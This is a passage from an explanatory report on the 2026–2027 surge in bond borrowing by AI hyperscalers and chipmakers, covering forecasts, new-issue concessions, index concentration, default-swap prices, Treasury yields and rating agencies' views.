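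If Goldman's $440 billion forecast is right, the five companies will sell roughly 50% more debt in 2027 than they had sold in 2026 by early November. Papai estimated that hyperscalers and chipmakers have only about $45 billion of bonds maturing in 2027 and 2028 combined, so very little of the new debt will replace old debt. When a bank sells a new bond, it often repays an old one at about the same time, and investors can put that money into the new bond. Buyers of the hyperscalers' bonds, however, will mostly have to find new money or sell other investments.

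Papai's own projection, made in September, was lower, at about $340 billion for hyperscalers and chipmakers together, some 40% more than in 2026. Papai called this a rough extrapolation, not an official Goldman forecast. It was based on hyperscaler spending of about $930 billion, 37.5% of it financed by debt, and $50 billion to $75 billion of bonds from chipmakers. Those assumptions don't exactly match the projection, since they give about $400 billion to $425 billion in all currencies, or about $295 billion to $320 billion if only 70% of the hyperscalers' bonds are in dollars, as Papai also assumed.

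The increase may be sharper in Europe, where the market is smaller. The French bank BNP Paribas expects the net supply of investment-grade corporate bonds in euros to grow 83% in 2027, to €192 billion. It thinks US companies could sell €80 billion to €90 billion of euro bonds, with hyperscalers as the main borrowers.

### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Most forecasts for 2026 were too low, including some from the middle of the year. In July, *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that the five hyperscalers were expected to sell $175 billion of debt in 2026, without naming the forecaster. By Goldman's count, they had already sold $194 billion in the first half.

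Goldman forecast that the companies would sell $250 billion of debt over the full year, which left $56 billion for the second half. By early November they had sold $102 billion in the second half, which took the year's total 18% above the forecast.

The shorter-term predictions were no more accurate. In September, Papai expected only one more senior bond from a hyperscaler in the fourth quarter. Goldman's credit strategists thought Microsoft would not need to borrow before the end of the year, but Microsoft proved them wrong in less than a day. IESE Insight's forecast of "some $300 billion" for 2026 was much closer to the total.

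Despite these errors, Goldman's 2027 forecast may not be too low. If companies sold bonds in November that they had planned to sell in 2027, they will need to sell fewer that year. But Goldman raised its 2027 forecast after the rush, so it evidently expected new borrowing needs to outweigh this effect.

Estimates of 2027 bond sales depend most on how much the companies are assumed to spend. If the five companies exceed Goldman's figure of $440 billion by the same 18%, they will sell about $520 billion of bonds in 2027. If they spend $930 billion, as Papai assumed, and finance 35% of it with bonds, they will sell about $325 billion, slightly more than in 2026.

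## How can heavy borrowing by a few companies make bond prices swing more?

Heavy borrowing by a few companies can make bond prices swing more by causing bonds to be sold in bursts and by making prices that used to move separately move together. Without either effect, selling more bonds usually lowers their price, but a single lasting fall does not make the price volatile.

### New bonds push down the price of old ones

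A company that wants to borrow $25 billion in a day has to attract investors who were content with what they already owned. It does so by offering a new-issue concession, a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds pay. Suppose Amazon's ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 70 basis points and it offers new ones at 80. Holders of the old bonds can get 10 basis points more from the same borrower, so they sell the old bonds and buy the new ones until the gap closes. The new bonds' spread may fall to 70 if the issue is small, but if it is very large, the spread on the old bonds has to rise.

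Investors also sell other companies' bonds to raise cash for the new ones. When Amazon borrowed $25 billion in July 2026, investors sold bonds of Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as well as Amazon's own, according to 金融界's *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (2026). John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson compared this to selling one house to buy another, and did not think the companies' credit had worsened.

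The closest historical parallel is the European telecom industry around 2000, when phone companies borrowed heavily to pay for mobile licences. Newman and Rierson (2004), in *Illiquidity Spillovers*, measured how each new bond affected the spreads of other telecom bonds, after allowing for changes in share prices, company debt and interest rates. They estimated that Deutsche Telekom's €15.5 billion bond sale in June 2000 raised spreads across the industry by about 10 basis points in the week of the sale. Half of the effect had faded after 15 trading days. In weeks with a new bond, the sales accounted for about 71% of the variation in spread changes.

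Newman and Rierson found that the rise in spreads was greatest in the week of the sale and then faded, which suggests that the added supply of bonds caused it. Bad news about the borrower would instead have lowered prices permanently, starting when the company announced the sale.

They attribute it to dealers, the banks and trading desks that take much of a new bond at first and then look for long-term owners. A dealer with too many Deutsche Telekom bonds does not want to hold many from France Telecom too, because both would lose value if the industry got into trouble. In the model, the dealer's stock of the new bond t days after the sale is:

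stock = normal stock + S × e^(−λt)

S is the excess the dealer took on, and λ measures how quickly the dealer finds buyers for it. A half-life of 15 trading days implies a λ of about 0.046 per day. As the excess shrinks, the dealer becomes willing to hold other telecom bonds again, and their spreads fall back.

The same sale might matter less in today's larger market. Deutsche Telekom's bonds added about 15% to the €100 billion of European telecom debt then outstanding. Technology companies have just over $1 trillion of bonds in the US investment-grade market (Versey, 2026, *AI boom highlights a flawed bond market*), so a $25 billion sale adds only about 2.5%. Yet on the day of Amazon's July sale, the spread on one of Alphabet's long bonds rose by 12 basis points, although Alphabet was not selling any bonds. This rise is for one bond on one day, but it is about as large as the average effect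 in the telecom study.

Large bonds are easier to sell because more of them are in circulation, so investors should accept a lower yield on them. Adelson and Wang (2021), in *Liquidity and price pressure in the corporate bond market*, confirmed that very large bonds trade more easily. But these bonds had higher spreads at issue than those of similar companies, and issuing them lowered the price of the same companies' existing bonds. The benefit may come later, in a bad month when holders of smaller bonds can't find a buyer at all.

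### Why it matters that several companies borrow at once

Investors can absorb a lot of one company's debt if they see other bonds as good substitutes. In *Corporate Bond Multipliers*, Chaudhary, Fu and Li (2026) estimated how far bond prices move when mutual funds buy or sell because savers added or withdrew money. Their "multiplier" is the percentage change in price when demand changes by 1% of the bonds outstanding.

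| Demand changes for | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One bond | 0.06 (not statistically different from zero) |
| Bonds with the same rating and similar maturity | 0.3 |
| A whole rating group, such as all AA bonds | 3.94 |

If funds sell only Alphabet's ten-year bond, its price barely moves because other investors swap similar bonds for it. But if funds sell every AA bond, prices have to fall much further to draw investors from A-rated bonds or another kind of asset. The effect on prices was larger for long-dated bonds and faded after about two quarters.

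Extra supply should affect prices much like an equal drop in demand, so a rush of bond sales by several AA companies should move prices more than the same amount sold by one. AI-linked companies, including Nvidia, now make up 34.6% of Bloomberg's index of AA corporate bonds, up from 0.6% in 2020, according to a MetLife Investment Management estimate reported in Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors*. An investor who wants AA bonds but already has enough AI debt can therefore choose from only about two thirds of the index.

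The multiplier itself does not apply to AI borrowing. It would imply that 10% more AA bonds lowers their price by almost 40%, and nothing like that has happened. The multiplier describes small, unexpected changes within a quarter, but investors have known for more than a year that the hyperscalers would keep borrowing.

### Limits on holdings of one company

Many investors cap the share of their portfolio that they lend to any one company, so that a single default cannot ruin them. Suppose that 100 funds each manage $10 billion and may put no more than 2% into one borrower. Together they can hold at most $20 billion of its bonds. If they already own $15 billion, they can buy only half of a new $10 billion issue, whatever yield the company offers. The company has to sell the other half to investors who had so far chosen not to buy, and they will want a lower price.

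Investors can reach these limits sooner than their holdings of a company's own bonds would indicate. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said some institutions were close to their caps once they counted debt from related entities, such as data-center ventures that a technology company backs, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report.

Selling bonds in other currencies brings in new buyers, but it takes less borrowing to saturate a small market. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Amazon already account for about 3% of investment-grade corporate bonds in Canadian dollars, and that their arrival gives local investors more of the high-quality bonds that many of them want in their own currency.

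Higher yields should bring in buyers who are still below their caps. M&G's *Tech issues* notes that the hyperscalers' bonds pay more than those of some financially weaker companies, which gives investors a good reason to switch into them. Other investors are keeping cash ready in case spreads widen further. Holding back lowers bond prices now, but if these investors buy when spreads widen, they will limit the next fall.

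Borrowers normally help steady the market too, because they sell fewer bonds when yields rise, but the hyperscalers may not cut back. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* reported that John Queen of Capital Group asked whether companies that expect a return of 30% to 50% on AI would care about paying an extra 50 or 100 basis points. An extra 100 basis points on Meta's $25 billion sale in April would cost $250 million a year, less than 0.2% of its planned capital spending for 2026. If companies sell the same amount at almost any yield, the yield has to rise until enough buyers appear.

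### Large sales that surprise investors

Fund managers can prepare for a bond sale they know about, for example by saving the coupons they receive. A surprise sale forces them to find the money within hours. In October, *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported that credit strategists blamed "poorly telegraphed" AI borrowing for straining portfolios. Surprise sales also make investors warier of the next deal. Anyone who bought Amazon's bonds in March saw the company return to the market in July, and now has reason to ask for extra yield in case it happens again.

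This secrecy is partly the banks' choice. Underwriters, the banks that arrange bond sales, publish weekly forecasts of how much companies will borrow, but 华尔街见闻 reported in August that they had begun to leave out very large technology deals. A $20 billion jump in a forecast reveals the deal, and investors may then sell the company's existing bonds before the new sale. Newman and Rierson's model also predicts that prices start to fall before a scheduled sale. Secrecy prevents this early fall but makes the fall on the day of the sale more sudden.

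The telecom estimates can illustrate how much the timing of bond sales matters. Suppose a large sale raises the industry's spreads by 10 basis points, half of this fades in three weeks, and the effects of successive sales add up. With one such sale every three weeks, spreads would eventually swing between 10 and 20 basis points above normal. If the companies instead sold a third as much every week, spreads would eventually stay between about 13 and 16 basis points above normal. The average is about 14 in both cases, so the companies would pay about the same to borrow, but the swings would be a third as large with weekly sales.

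Telecom companies tried to avoid selling bonds at the same time as each other. Newman and Rierson found that the 94 sales in their sample were further apart than chance would explain, and Telecom Italia postponed a €10 billion sale because of competing deals. But wanting to avoid competing sales can also make companies hurry to borrow before their rivals do, which may partly explain the hyperscalers' rush of sales from 29 October.

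Companies can calm investors by promising not to sell more bonds for a set period. When Meta borrowed in April, it told buyers that it would not sell bonds again before the fourth quarter, which reportedly steadied demand. Alphabet said in August that it would not sell bonds in the US market again in 2026, but this left it free to sell in euros in November.

Price swings also depend on who buys the bonds. In a $12.5 billion financing of a Meta data center, the banks sold more of the bonds to pension funds and insurers and fewer to short-term traders. The spread narrowed soon after the sale, while many other large technology bonds had lost value in their first days. The borrower had to offer a larger concession to attract these long-term owners.

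### Index funds and forced trades

A bond index fund holds the bonds in an index instead of choosing among them. In most bond indices, each company's weight is the market value of its bonds divided by the value of all the bonds in the index, so the more a company borrows, the more of its debt the funds have to own. If savers put in no new money, managers pay for that debt by selling a little of everything else, including the bonds of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

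The five hyperscalers made up 4.85% of the Bloomberg US Corporate Index in late 2026, up from 2.67% at the end of 2024, according to Hedgeweek. Their bonds have an average duration of 8.4 years, against 6.4 for the index, so they account for 6.3% of its interest-rate risk. The broader category of all AI-related debt makes up about 15% of the US investment-grade market, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*.

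Versey, the chief executive of Aviva Investors, argues that this creates a loop in which new borrowing raises a company's weight in the index, index funds have to buy more of its bonds, and their buying keeps yields too low to discourage more borrowing. Versey cites the US shale boom of the 2010s, when energy companies' spreads stayed narrow as their share of the index grew, until the cycle turned and investors suffered heavy losses. In this account, index funds make prices calmer for years but make the eventual fall steeper.

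Aviva Investors sells actively managed funds, so it gains if savers distrust index funds. The loop also fits 2026 poorly, because investors demanded wider spreads from AI borrowers than from other investment-grade companies. That gap should not have opened if index funds had been setting the price.

The funds that track this index are also tiny compared with it. Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes* put the index at $7.5 trillion and the two main exchange-traded funds that track it at about $3.8 billion combined. If a company issued a $25 billion bond, those two funds would have to buy only about $13 million of it. Much larger funds that track broader indices would buy some too, but active investors would still have to buy most of it. Managers at Bloomberg and ICE, which run bond indices, told the magazine that AI debt had so far changed their indices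 little. PIMCO, a large bond investor, found that the hyperscalers' share had grown less than telecom companies' share did in the late 1990s.

Forced selling is a more serious danger than forced buying. If a company loses its investment-grade rating, its bonds leave the investment-grade indices, and the funds that track them have to sell at about the same time. Oracle is the obvious candidate for such a downgrade. S&P cut it to BBB- in July, one step above junk, and Hedgeweek reported that a fall to junk would remove about $94 billion of bonds from the indices. A further S&P downgrade alone would not remove Oracle from Bloomberg's indices, which use the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Fitch still rated Oracle BBB in November.

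Companies can also drop out of the AA index while still rated well above junk. Many pension schemes use the average yield on AA bonds to calculate what their future payments are worth today. AI companies' bonds yield more than other AA bonds, so if several of these companies lost that rating, the average yield would fall and the schemes' obligations would look larger. The schemes would also lose money on any downgraded bonds they owned.

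### When the same news moves shares and bonds

Investors own bonds partly to protect themselves when shares fall, but bonds offer less protection if the same companies dominate both markets. The ten largest companies make up about 39% of the S&P 500, according to Versey. Several of them are now also among the largest corporate borrowers. A disappointing report on AI revenue could lower the prices of their shares and bonds on the same day. Investors who lose on both may then sell unrelated bonds to reduce their risk.

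The companies also depend on each other. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* cites Alphabet's partnership with Oracle and Amazon's plan to buy a million chips from Nvidia. If Amazon cut that order, Nvidia would lose revenue, and investors might wonder whether Microsoft and Meta would cut theirs. The editorial warns that trouble at one company could cause "devastating volatility in spreads" across the market.

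Shares and bonds can move together only so closely, because bondholders can receive at most their coupons and their money back. Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion and has $100 billion of debt. If it loses a third of its value, shareholders lose $1 trillion, but the company is still worth 20 times what it owes. If a company worth $150 billion with the same debt loses a third of its value, almost nothing is left for shareholders and the bonds are in danger too. Pasquariello and Sandulescu (2022) found evidence in US trading data that how a company's shares and bonds move together depends on how likely investors think it is to default. Bad news about AI should therefore hurt Oracle's bonds more than Microsoft's.

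Some AI news should move a company's shares and bonds in opposite directions. If Meta cut its spending plans because it expected less demand for AI, its shares would probably fall, but its bonds might rise in price because the company would sell fewer new ones.

### How much volatility a larger AI share adds

A standard formula shows how the weight of AI bonds and their link to other bonds affect a whole index:

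σ² = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_B

Here σ is the volatility of the index, w is the weight of AI bonds, σ_A is their volatility, and σ_B is the volatility of the other bonds. The correlation ρ is 1 if the two groups always move in step and 0 if their movements are unrelated.

In this invented example, AI bonds have a volatility of 10% a year, other bonds have a volatility of 5%, and the correlation between them is 0.6. If AI bonds make up 5% of the index, the three terms in the index's variance are 0.25 for AI bonds, 22.56 for other bonds and 2.85 for the correlation between them. They add up to 25.66, and the square root gives an index volatility of 5.07%.

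| AI weight | Correlation | Volatility of other bonds | Index volatility | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 5% | 5.07% | – |
| 15% | 0.6 | 5% | 5.29% | 4% |
| 15% | 0.9 | 5% | 5.64% | 11% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 5.5% | 5.54% | 9% |

Tripling the weight of AI bonds makes the index only about 4% more volatile, even though these bonds are twice as volatile as the rest. With the same inputs, the hyperscalers' actual rise from 2.67% to 4.85% of the Bloomberg index would make it about 0.6% more volatile. A higher correlation between AI bonds and the rest has a larger effect, because the other bonds then offset less of each swing in AI debt.

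In the last row, AI bonds stay at 5% of the index but the other bonds become a tenth more volatile, which raises the index's volatility by 9%. So AI borrowing can add much more volatility to the whole corporate bond market through its effect on other companies' bonds than through its larger share of the index. Those bonds could become more volatile if, for instance, investors sell them to buy new AI debt. For someone who owns mainly technology bonds, the volatility of those bonds matters far more than these index effects.

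### Competition with government bonds

Insurers and pension funds owe money decades from now, so they buy long-dated bonds with payments timed to roughly match. Top-rated companies used to issue few such bonds, so these investors bought many Treasuries. Now they can lend to Alphabet or Amazon for forty years at a higher yield. If enough of them switch, the US government has to offer higher yields to attract other buyers, which lowers the prices of other dollar bonds too.

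Long maturities strengthen this effect. At the durations of Meta's April bonds, $25 billion of forty-year debt carries about as much interest-rate risk as $46 billion of ten-year debt. Dealers can also pass some of the pressure on to Treasuries for a few days. A dealer with unsold corporate bonds often sells Treasuries to protect itself against a general rise in yields, then buys them back once it has sold the bonds.

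On the day of Fitch's warning, Baird-Remba (2026) reported in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* that experts were debating how much this borrowing moves Treasury yields, as insurers and pension funds turned to technology debt.

The competition can also limit a fall in technology bond prices. If bad news about AI led investors to sell technology bonds, many would buy Treasuries instead. Treasury yields would then fall, which would offset part of the rise in the technology companies' spreads.

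## Did AI borrowing unsettle bond markets in 2026?

By 17 November 2026, AI borrowing had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs and caused bursts of volatility in their bond prices. It had little effect on most other investment-grade companies. Treasury yields moved much more than credit spreads, but they were especially volatile in September and early October, when AI companies sold almost no large bonds.

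### Investors placed fewer orders

A bond's cover ratio is the value of investors' orders divided by the amount the company sells. Apollo's *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026), a 15 July note based on Bloomberg data, shows the hyperscalers' ratio falling from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. The ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point over the same months, according to Ma, so demand weakened particularly for hyperscaler bonds.

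How far the ratio fell depends on when the orders are counted. Ma reported that Amazon's $25 billion sale in July drew orders for 2.5 times the bonds on offer, down from 3.2 times in March. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* put the July figure at 1.6. Orders peaked at $62 billion, or 2.5 times the sale, but some investors withdrew after Amazon lowered the yield it was offering, leaving almost $41 billion, or 1.6 times. Apollo's "below 2" is consistent with the final count.

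Peak orders fell less steadily than Apollo's figures imply. They were 4.2 times the amount of bonds Meta sold in October 2025, 3.8 times the amount it sold in April and 2.5 times the amount Amazon sold in July. Only a few hyperscalers sell bonds in any month, so the ratio can also change because the borrowers differ. Apollo also has a commercial interest, because it arranges private loans that compete with public bonds.

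A low cover ratio does not mean that a sale nearly failed. Amazon could have kept more orders by paying a higher yield, but it chose a lower one and still had $16 billion more in orders than it needed.

### New bonds became more expensive to sell

The new-issue concession is a better guide to what the companies paid for investors' reluctance. Two sets of figures show it rising:

| Deals | Concession | Source |
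|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, 2025 | 2.25 basis points (median) | LSEG |
| Hyperscalers, 2026 to late July | 12 basis points (median) | LSEG |
| AI-related, since the start of 2025 | About 8 basis points (average) | Goldman Sachs |
| AI-related, first days of November 2026 | About 18 basis points (average) | Goldman Sachs |
| Not AI-related | Under 7 basis points (average) | Goldman Sachs |

The LSEG figures come from Murugaboopathy (2026), a Reuters report of 29 July, and the Goldman figures from 华尔街见闻. Both samples are small, as the latest LSEG reading is based on a single Amazon sale and Goldman's November average covers less than a week. But other reports from the summer fit the same pattern. Amazon offered 18 to 21 basis points extra on its longest bonds in July, and CTV News' *US corporate AI debt surge tests investor limits as fatigue emerges* (2026) put Alphabet's concession in August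 at roughly 10 to 15 basis points.

Size may explain part of the gap between AI deals and the rest. By early November, Goldman had counted 27 dollar investment-grade sales of more than $10 billion in 2026. The 14 related to AI raised about $330 billion, an average of about $24 billion, while the other 13 averaged about $13 billion. A company that wants to sell twice as many bonds in a day usually has to offer a higher yield, whatever its business. But some large deals outside AI sold easily. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters, in the report KSL carried in September, that recent bonds to pay for pharmaceutical and insurance takeovers had needed little or no concession.

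The 11-basis-point gap in Goldman's averages costs a hyperscaler very little. On a $25 billion bond, it comes to $27.5 million a year (0.0011 × $25 billion), or $275 million over ten years. Meta plans to invest at least $135 billion in 2026, and at that rate it would spend $27.5 million in less than two hours.

Investors who already own the company's bonds can lose far more. Sage Advisory, an investment firm, found that Amazon's July sale widened the spread on a 30-year bond issued earlier in the year by about 20 basis points. That bond had a spread duration of about 14, so its price fell by nearly 3%. Sage put the hyperscalers' dollar debt at more than $360 billion in July. The average duration was 8.4 years, so if spreads on all of it rose by 11 basis points, holders would lose about $3.3 billion on paper.

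### AI bonds and the rest of the market moved apart

Investors began to treat AI borrowers as a separate part of the investment-grade market. On 5 November, AI companies' investment-grade bonds yielded about 148 basis points more than Treasuries, compared with 77 for the rest of the market, according to Bank of America figures in MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). AI bonds have longer maturities on average, and longer bonds usually carry wider spreads, so the 71-point difference is not entirely due to the risk investors see in AI.

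These companies had paid no penalty a year earlier. 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！1500億美元融資潮恐衝擊信用債市* (2026), published on the Taiwanese financial news site on 15 October, reported a calculation by the Goldman trader Jeffrey Papai. When he removed the five hyperscalers, Nvidia, AMD, Super Micro and Broadcom from the investment-grade index, the spread on the remaining bonds was 2 to 2.5 basis points narrower than that of the whole index. In October 2025 it had been 0.5 basis points wider, so the nine companies were then paying less than other borrowers.

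Those small numbers conceal a large change, because the nine companies are a small part of the index. If they have a weight of w, then:

effect on the index's spread = w × (their average spread − the average spread of all other companies)

Dividing the effect by the weight gives the gap between the two groups:

| | Weight in the index | Gap to other companies | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
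| Nine companies, October 2025 | Just under 4% | About −12 basis points | −0.5 |
| Nine companies, October 2026 | Just over 6% | About +33 to +42 | +2 to +2.5 |
| Bank of America's AI group, 5 November 2026 | About 5% | +71 | +3.6 |

The nine companies' spread therefore rose by about 50 basis points relative to other companies in a year. In a separate comparison, Bank of America also found that spreads on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds had widened clearly more in 2026 than those of highly rated industrial companies outside AI, according to Xinhua's *美科技巨头隐性债务风险令市场担忧* (2026), which did not give the size of the difference.

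The market as a whole barely moved. Goldman put the March peak in the average dollar investment-grade spread at 93 basis points, and on 4 November the average was within 4 points of that. Both levels are low by historical standards. Between 15 August and 15 October the average widened by one basis point, although the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates again. Early in the previous two rounds of rate rises, spreads widened by 27 points (2015 to 2016) and 15 points (2022).

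By early November 2026, dollar investment-grade bonds had returned only 0.1% more than Treasuries for the year, and high-yield bonds had returned no more than Treasuries. These excess returns leave out most of the effect of changes in government yields, so they help show how spreads moved. At an unchanged spread of about 80 basis points, investment-grade bonds would have earned roughly 0.7% more than Treasuries in ten months. Falling bond prices wiped out about 0.6% of that, which corresponds to a rise in spreads of about 9 basis points at the index's duration of 6.4.

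Judging by the change in their effect on the index, the nine AI companies can account directly for about 3 of those 9 points, though the dates don't match exactly: Papai's comparison runs from October to October, and Goldman's returns start in January. The other 6 came from other companies' bonds. Some of that may be a side effect of AI borrowing, if investors sold those bonds to buy AI debt. But euro high-yield bonds, a market where no hyperscaler borrows, did worse than either dollar group, returning 1.0% less than government bonds.

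### Default insurance on Oracle and CoreWeave

A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, and its yearly price rises when investors become more worried. Oracle's five-year swap cost a then-record 261 basis points in early October, or $261,000 a year to insure $10 million of its debt. Swaps on the chipmaker Broadcom also reached a record, at 136 basis points. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (Dimauro, 2026) reported on 15 October that investors were buying protection against defaults by Oracle and CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power for AI.

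S&P Global Market Intelligence's October data, which Xinhua cited, had Oracle's swap rising to nearly 300 points at one stage and CoreWeave's passing 1,100. From the second price, a pricing model gave CoreWeave a 64% chance of defaulting within five years, up from 30% a year earlier. A simple version of that calculation is:

yearly default rate ≈ swap price ÷ (1 − share of the debt that lenders recover)

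If lenders recover 40%, as traders often assume, a price of 11% a year implies a default rate of about 18% a year, or 60% over five years. Oracle's 261 points would imply about 20% over five years. These probabilities are too high to take literally, because sellers of the insurance charge for bearing the risk as well as for expected losses. Fitch affirmed Oracle's BBB rating weeks later.

CoreWeave's swap has little bearing on Fitch's warning, which concerned the largest technology companies. Oracle is one of those, but some investors treat it as a bellwether for AI, so some of the demand for its swaps may come from people insuring against a general AI bust. Swaps on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also rose to historic highs in October. Portfolio managers told Reuters in September that they were not worried about hyperscalers defaulting but were bothered by the amount and unpredictability of the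 borrowing.

### Higher costs or more volatility?

Most of this evidence concerns the level of borrowing costs rather than their volatility. Concessions, cover ratios and returns over Treasuries can all worsen while spreads rise slowly and steadily.

The obvious way to measure volatility in hyperscalers' spreads is to compare the standard deviation of their daily or weekly changes with earlier years and with similar companies outside AI, but no such figure for 2026 seems to be public. The best substitute is the timing of the moves. Papai compared a basket of AI companies' debt with the calendar of their bond sales and found that spreads widened markedly at the start of each wave of borrowing, then narrowed in quiet periods such as May and September. Sage similarly wrote in July that each very large deal had pushed spreads wider before they stabilised and partly recovered.

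This cycle of spreads widening and then recovering is good evidence that AI borrowing made AI companies' own bonds more volatile. It matches what economists found when European telecom companies borrowed heavily around 2000. Neither Papai's account nor Sage's gives the size of a typical swing, but the 20-point move in Amazon's 30-year bond is one large example.

Other companies' spreads show much less sign of volatility. A change of one basis point in two months could hide large swings in between, but investors did not behave as if the market were unstable. They added about $12 billion to investment-grade funds in the six weeks after the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in late August. In September, spreads made up less than 13% of the total yield on investment-grade bonds, the lowest share on record, compared with more than 80% during the crises of 2008 and 2020. The low share partly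 reflects high government yields, since a spread of 78 basis points is 13% of a 6% yield but almost 20% of a 4% yield.

The bond market was less calm in late October and early November. In September the average yield was about 6%, and Goldman put the spread at less than 13% of the yield, or no more than about 78 basis points. By 4 November, just after the hyperscalers had sold $67 billion of bonds, Goldman put the spread at 89 basis points. These figures suggest a market-wide rise of about 11 points, though they may use different indices. Bank of America's figures imply an average spread of only about 81 on 5 November, which would make the rise closer to 3 points.

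If the rise really was 11 points, AI companies' bonds can't have caused it alone. Those bonds make up 6% of the index, so their average spread would have had to rise by about 180 points, but the whole spread was only 148. Other companies' bonds must have fallen too, either because investors sold them to buy AI debt or because of the elections and interest rates.

The MOVE index uses the prices of options on Treasuries to measure how much traders expect yields to vary. It rose above 110 in the early autumn, which implies a typical daily move in yields of about 7 basis points. Treasury yields could therefore move further in one day than the average investment-grade spread had moved in two months.

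The hyperscalers never lost access to the bond market. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in late October, its first bond sale in nine years. But some banks became more cautious about lending to AI projects, even when a leading technology company guaranteed the payments, according to a Reuters report that Xinhua cited.

### Interest rates, deficits and oil

The ten-year Treasury yield was above 5.3% in early October, its highest since 2002, according to The Straits Times. Some analysts partly blamed AI borrowing. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial, for example, argued that some investors might choose Microsoft's debt over Treasuries. In August, CTV News called the surge in AI bonds amid heavy government spending a leading factor in higher Treasury yields.

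The autumn pause in borrowing is a rough test of that claim. Papai counted 23 AI-related deals of $3 billion or more since September 2025, worth $378 billion, but none in September or the first half of October 2026. If new AI bonds had been the main cause of rising Treasury yields, yields should have eased during those weeks. Instead, they reached their highest level in 24 years, and the MOVE index rose.

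The test isn't decisive, because investors knew that Goldman expected the hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027 and may have demanded higher yields in advance. Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group thought AI debt would keep yields high even if the war with Iran and the oil market calmed down. Still, expected supply would have to outweigh several more immediate causes.

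The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, and investors expected further increases. The war and expensive energy had pushed up inflation, which makes fixed payments worth less and leads bondholders to ask for higher yields. The US government was also heading for a deficit of about $2 trillion in the fiscal year. The five hyperscalers had sold $296 billion of bonds by early November, only about a seventh of that deficit. Goldman's much broader count of AI-related debt worldwide was $687 billion, or about a third of the deficit.

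Hedge funds may have made the swings larger, because they buy and sell far more quickly than pension funds and insurers. They held a record 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025 and have since cut that share.

Government bonds were also under strain in France, where US technology companies matter much less. Papai found that about a quarter of French corporate bonds yielded less than French government bonds. Investors there seem to have worried more about the government's finances than about companies' debts.

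### The share sell-off of 5 November

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and many state offices, and many of the winners had promised to restrict data centers. Two days later, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 by 6.4%. Investors lost more than $3 trillion, a record for one day, and recovered some of it the next day. Xinhua also blamed doubts about whether AI spending would pay off and signals from Federal Reserve officials that interest rates might rise further.

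Goldman's reading shows that spreads were already close to their March peak the day before shares fell, so the fall cannot explain that level. It may have affected Bank of America's figure of 148 points, which is from the day of the fall, but there is no way to tell by how much without a reading from earlier that week.

Some investors hoped that new limits on data centers would help the hyperscalers' existing bonds by reducing the supply of new ones. Goldman's economists thought that temporary state bans might affect about 45% of planned US data-center capacity. The limits would hurt companies that depend on finishing a particular data center, so their debt could lose value while Microsoft's or Alphabet's gained.

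Investment-grade bonds held up well as shares kept falling. By late November the S&P 500 was down nearly 10% from its peak, but average spreads had widened by only 11 basis points, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). Spreads had been higher about three quarters of the time since the 2008 crisis.

### How much of the movement came from AI borrowing

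AI probably explains most of the change in spreads on hyperscalers' bonds relative to those of other companies. A rise of 50 basis points in spread lowers the price of a bond with a duration of 8.4 by about 4%. The direct effect on the average investment-grade bond was about 3 basis points, or 0.2% of the price.

Holders of the same bonds lost more from rising government yields. Meta paid 5.25%, including its credit spread, to borrow for ten years in April. By early October the US government was paying more than that, so the Treasury yield had risen by more than Meta's entire spread in April. If that spread was one percentage point, the rise in Treasury yields alone cut the price of Meta's bond by more than 7%. AI borrowing may have caused some of that rise too, but no estimate separates its share from those of inflation, the deficit and the Federal Reserve.

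The effect of the amount of borrowing is also hard to separate from that of doubts about AI. In July, JPMorgan's strategists attributed the widening in hyperscalers' spreads to investors pricing in faster bond sales. Colby Stilson of the investment firm Brown Advisory gave two reasons for being selective: the supply still to come and the difficulty of seeing what return the companies would earn on their investment.

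AI companies' spreads narrowed in September, when few new bonds were sold, which suggests that supply had been holding bond prices down. But the price of insuring Oracle's debt rose to a then-record in early October, before large bond sales resumed. Investors may have been preparing for more borrowing, since banks were already arranging about $150 billion of loans and bonds to pay for AI chips. They may also have doubted that Oracle could carry its existing debt.

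## Do other rating agencies see the same risk?

S&P, Moody's and a smaller agency, Morningstar DBRS, agree with Fitch that the hyperscalers will keep borrowing heavily in 2027, and they think the largest companies can afford it. S&P comes closest to Fitch's forecast of volatility, but it cites energy costs and geopolitics as well as AI. Moody's worries more about payments the companies have promised but do not yet count as debt. DBRS has a favourable outlook for AI and data centers.

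### Forecasts of spending and cash flow

S&P Global Ratings forecasts negative free cash flow at the five hyperscalers and SpaceX. According to its August summary, the models behind this forecast generally assume that AI revenue will start to grow faster, and capital spending more slowly, in 2028.

Moody's expects a similar shortfall at the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave. On 30 November it forecast that the six companies would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). It put their 2026 spending at $800 billion, against $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June. The gap is about $156 billion, although the two periods only partly overlap. By early November the five hyperscalers had sold bonds worth nearly twice that, so much of the money probably went into reserves or other uses.

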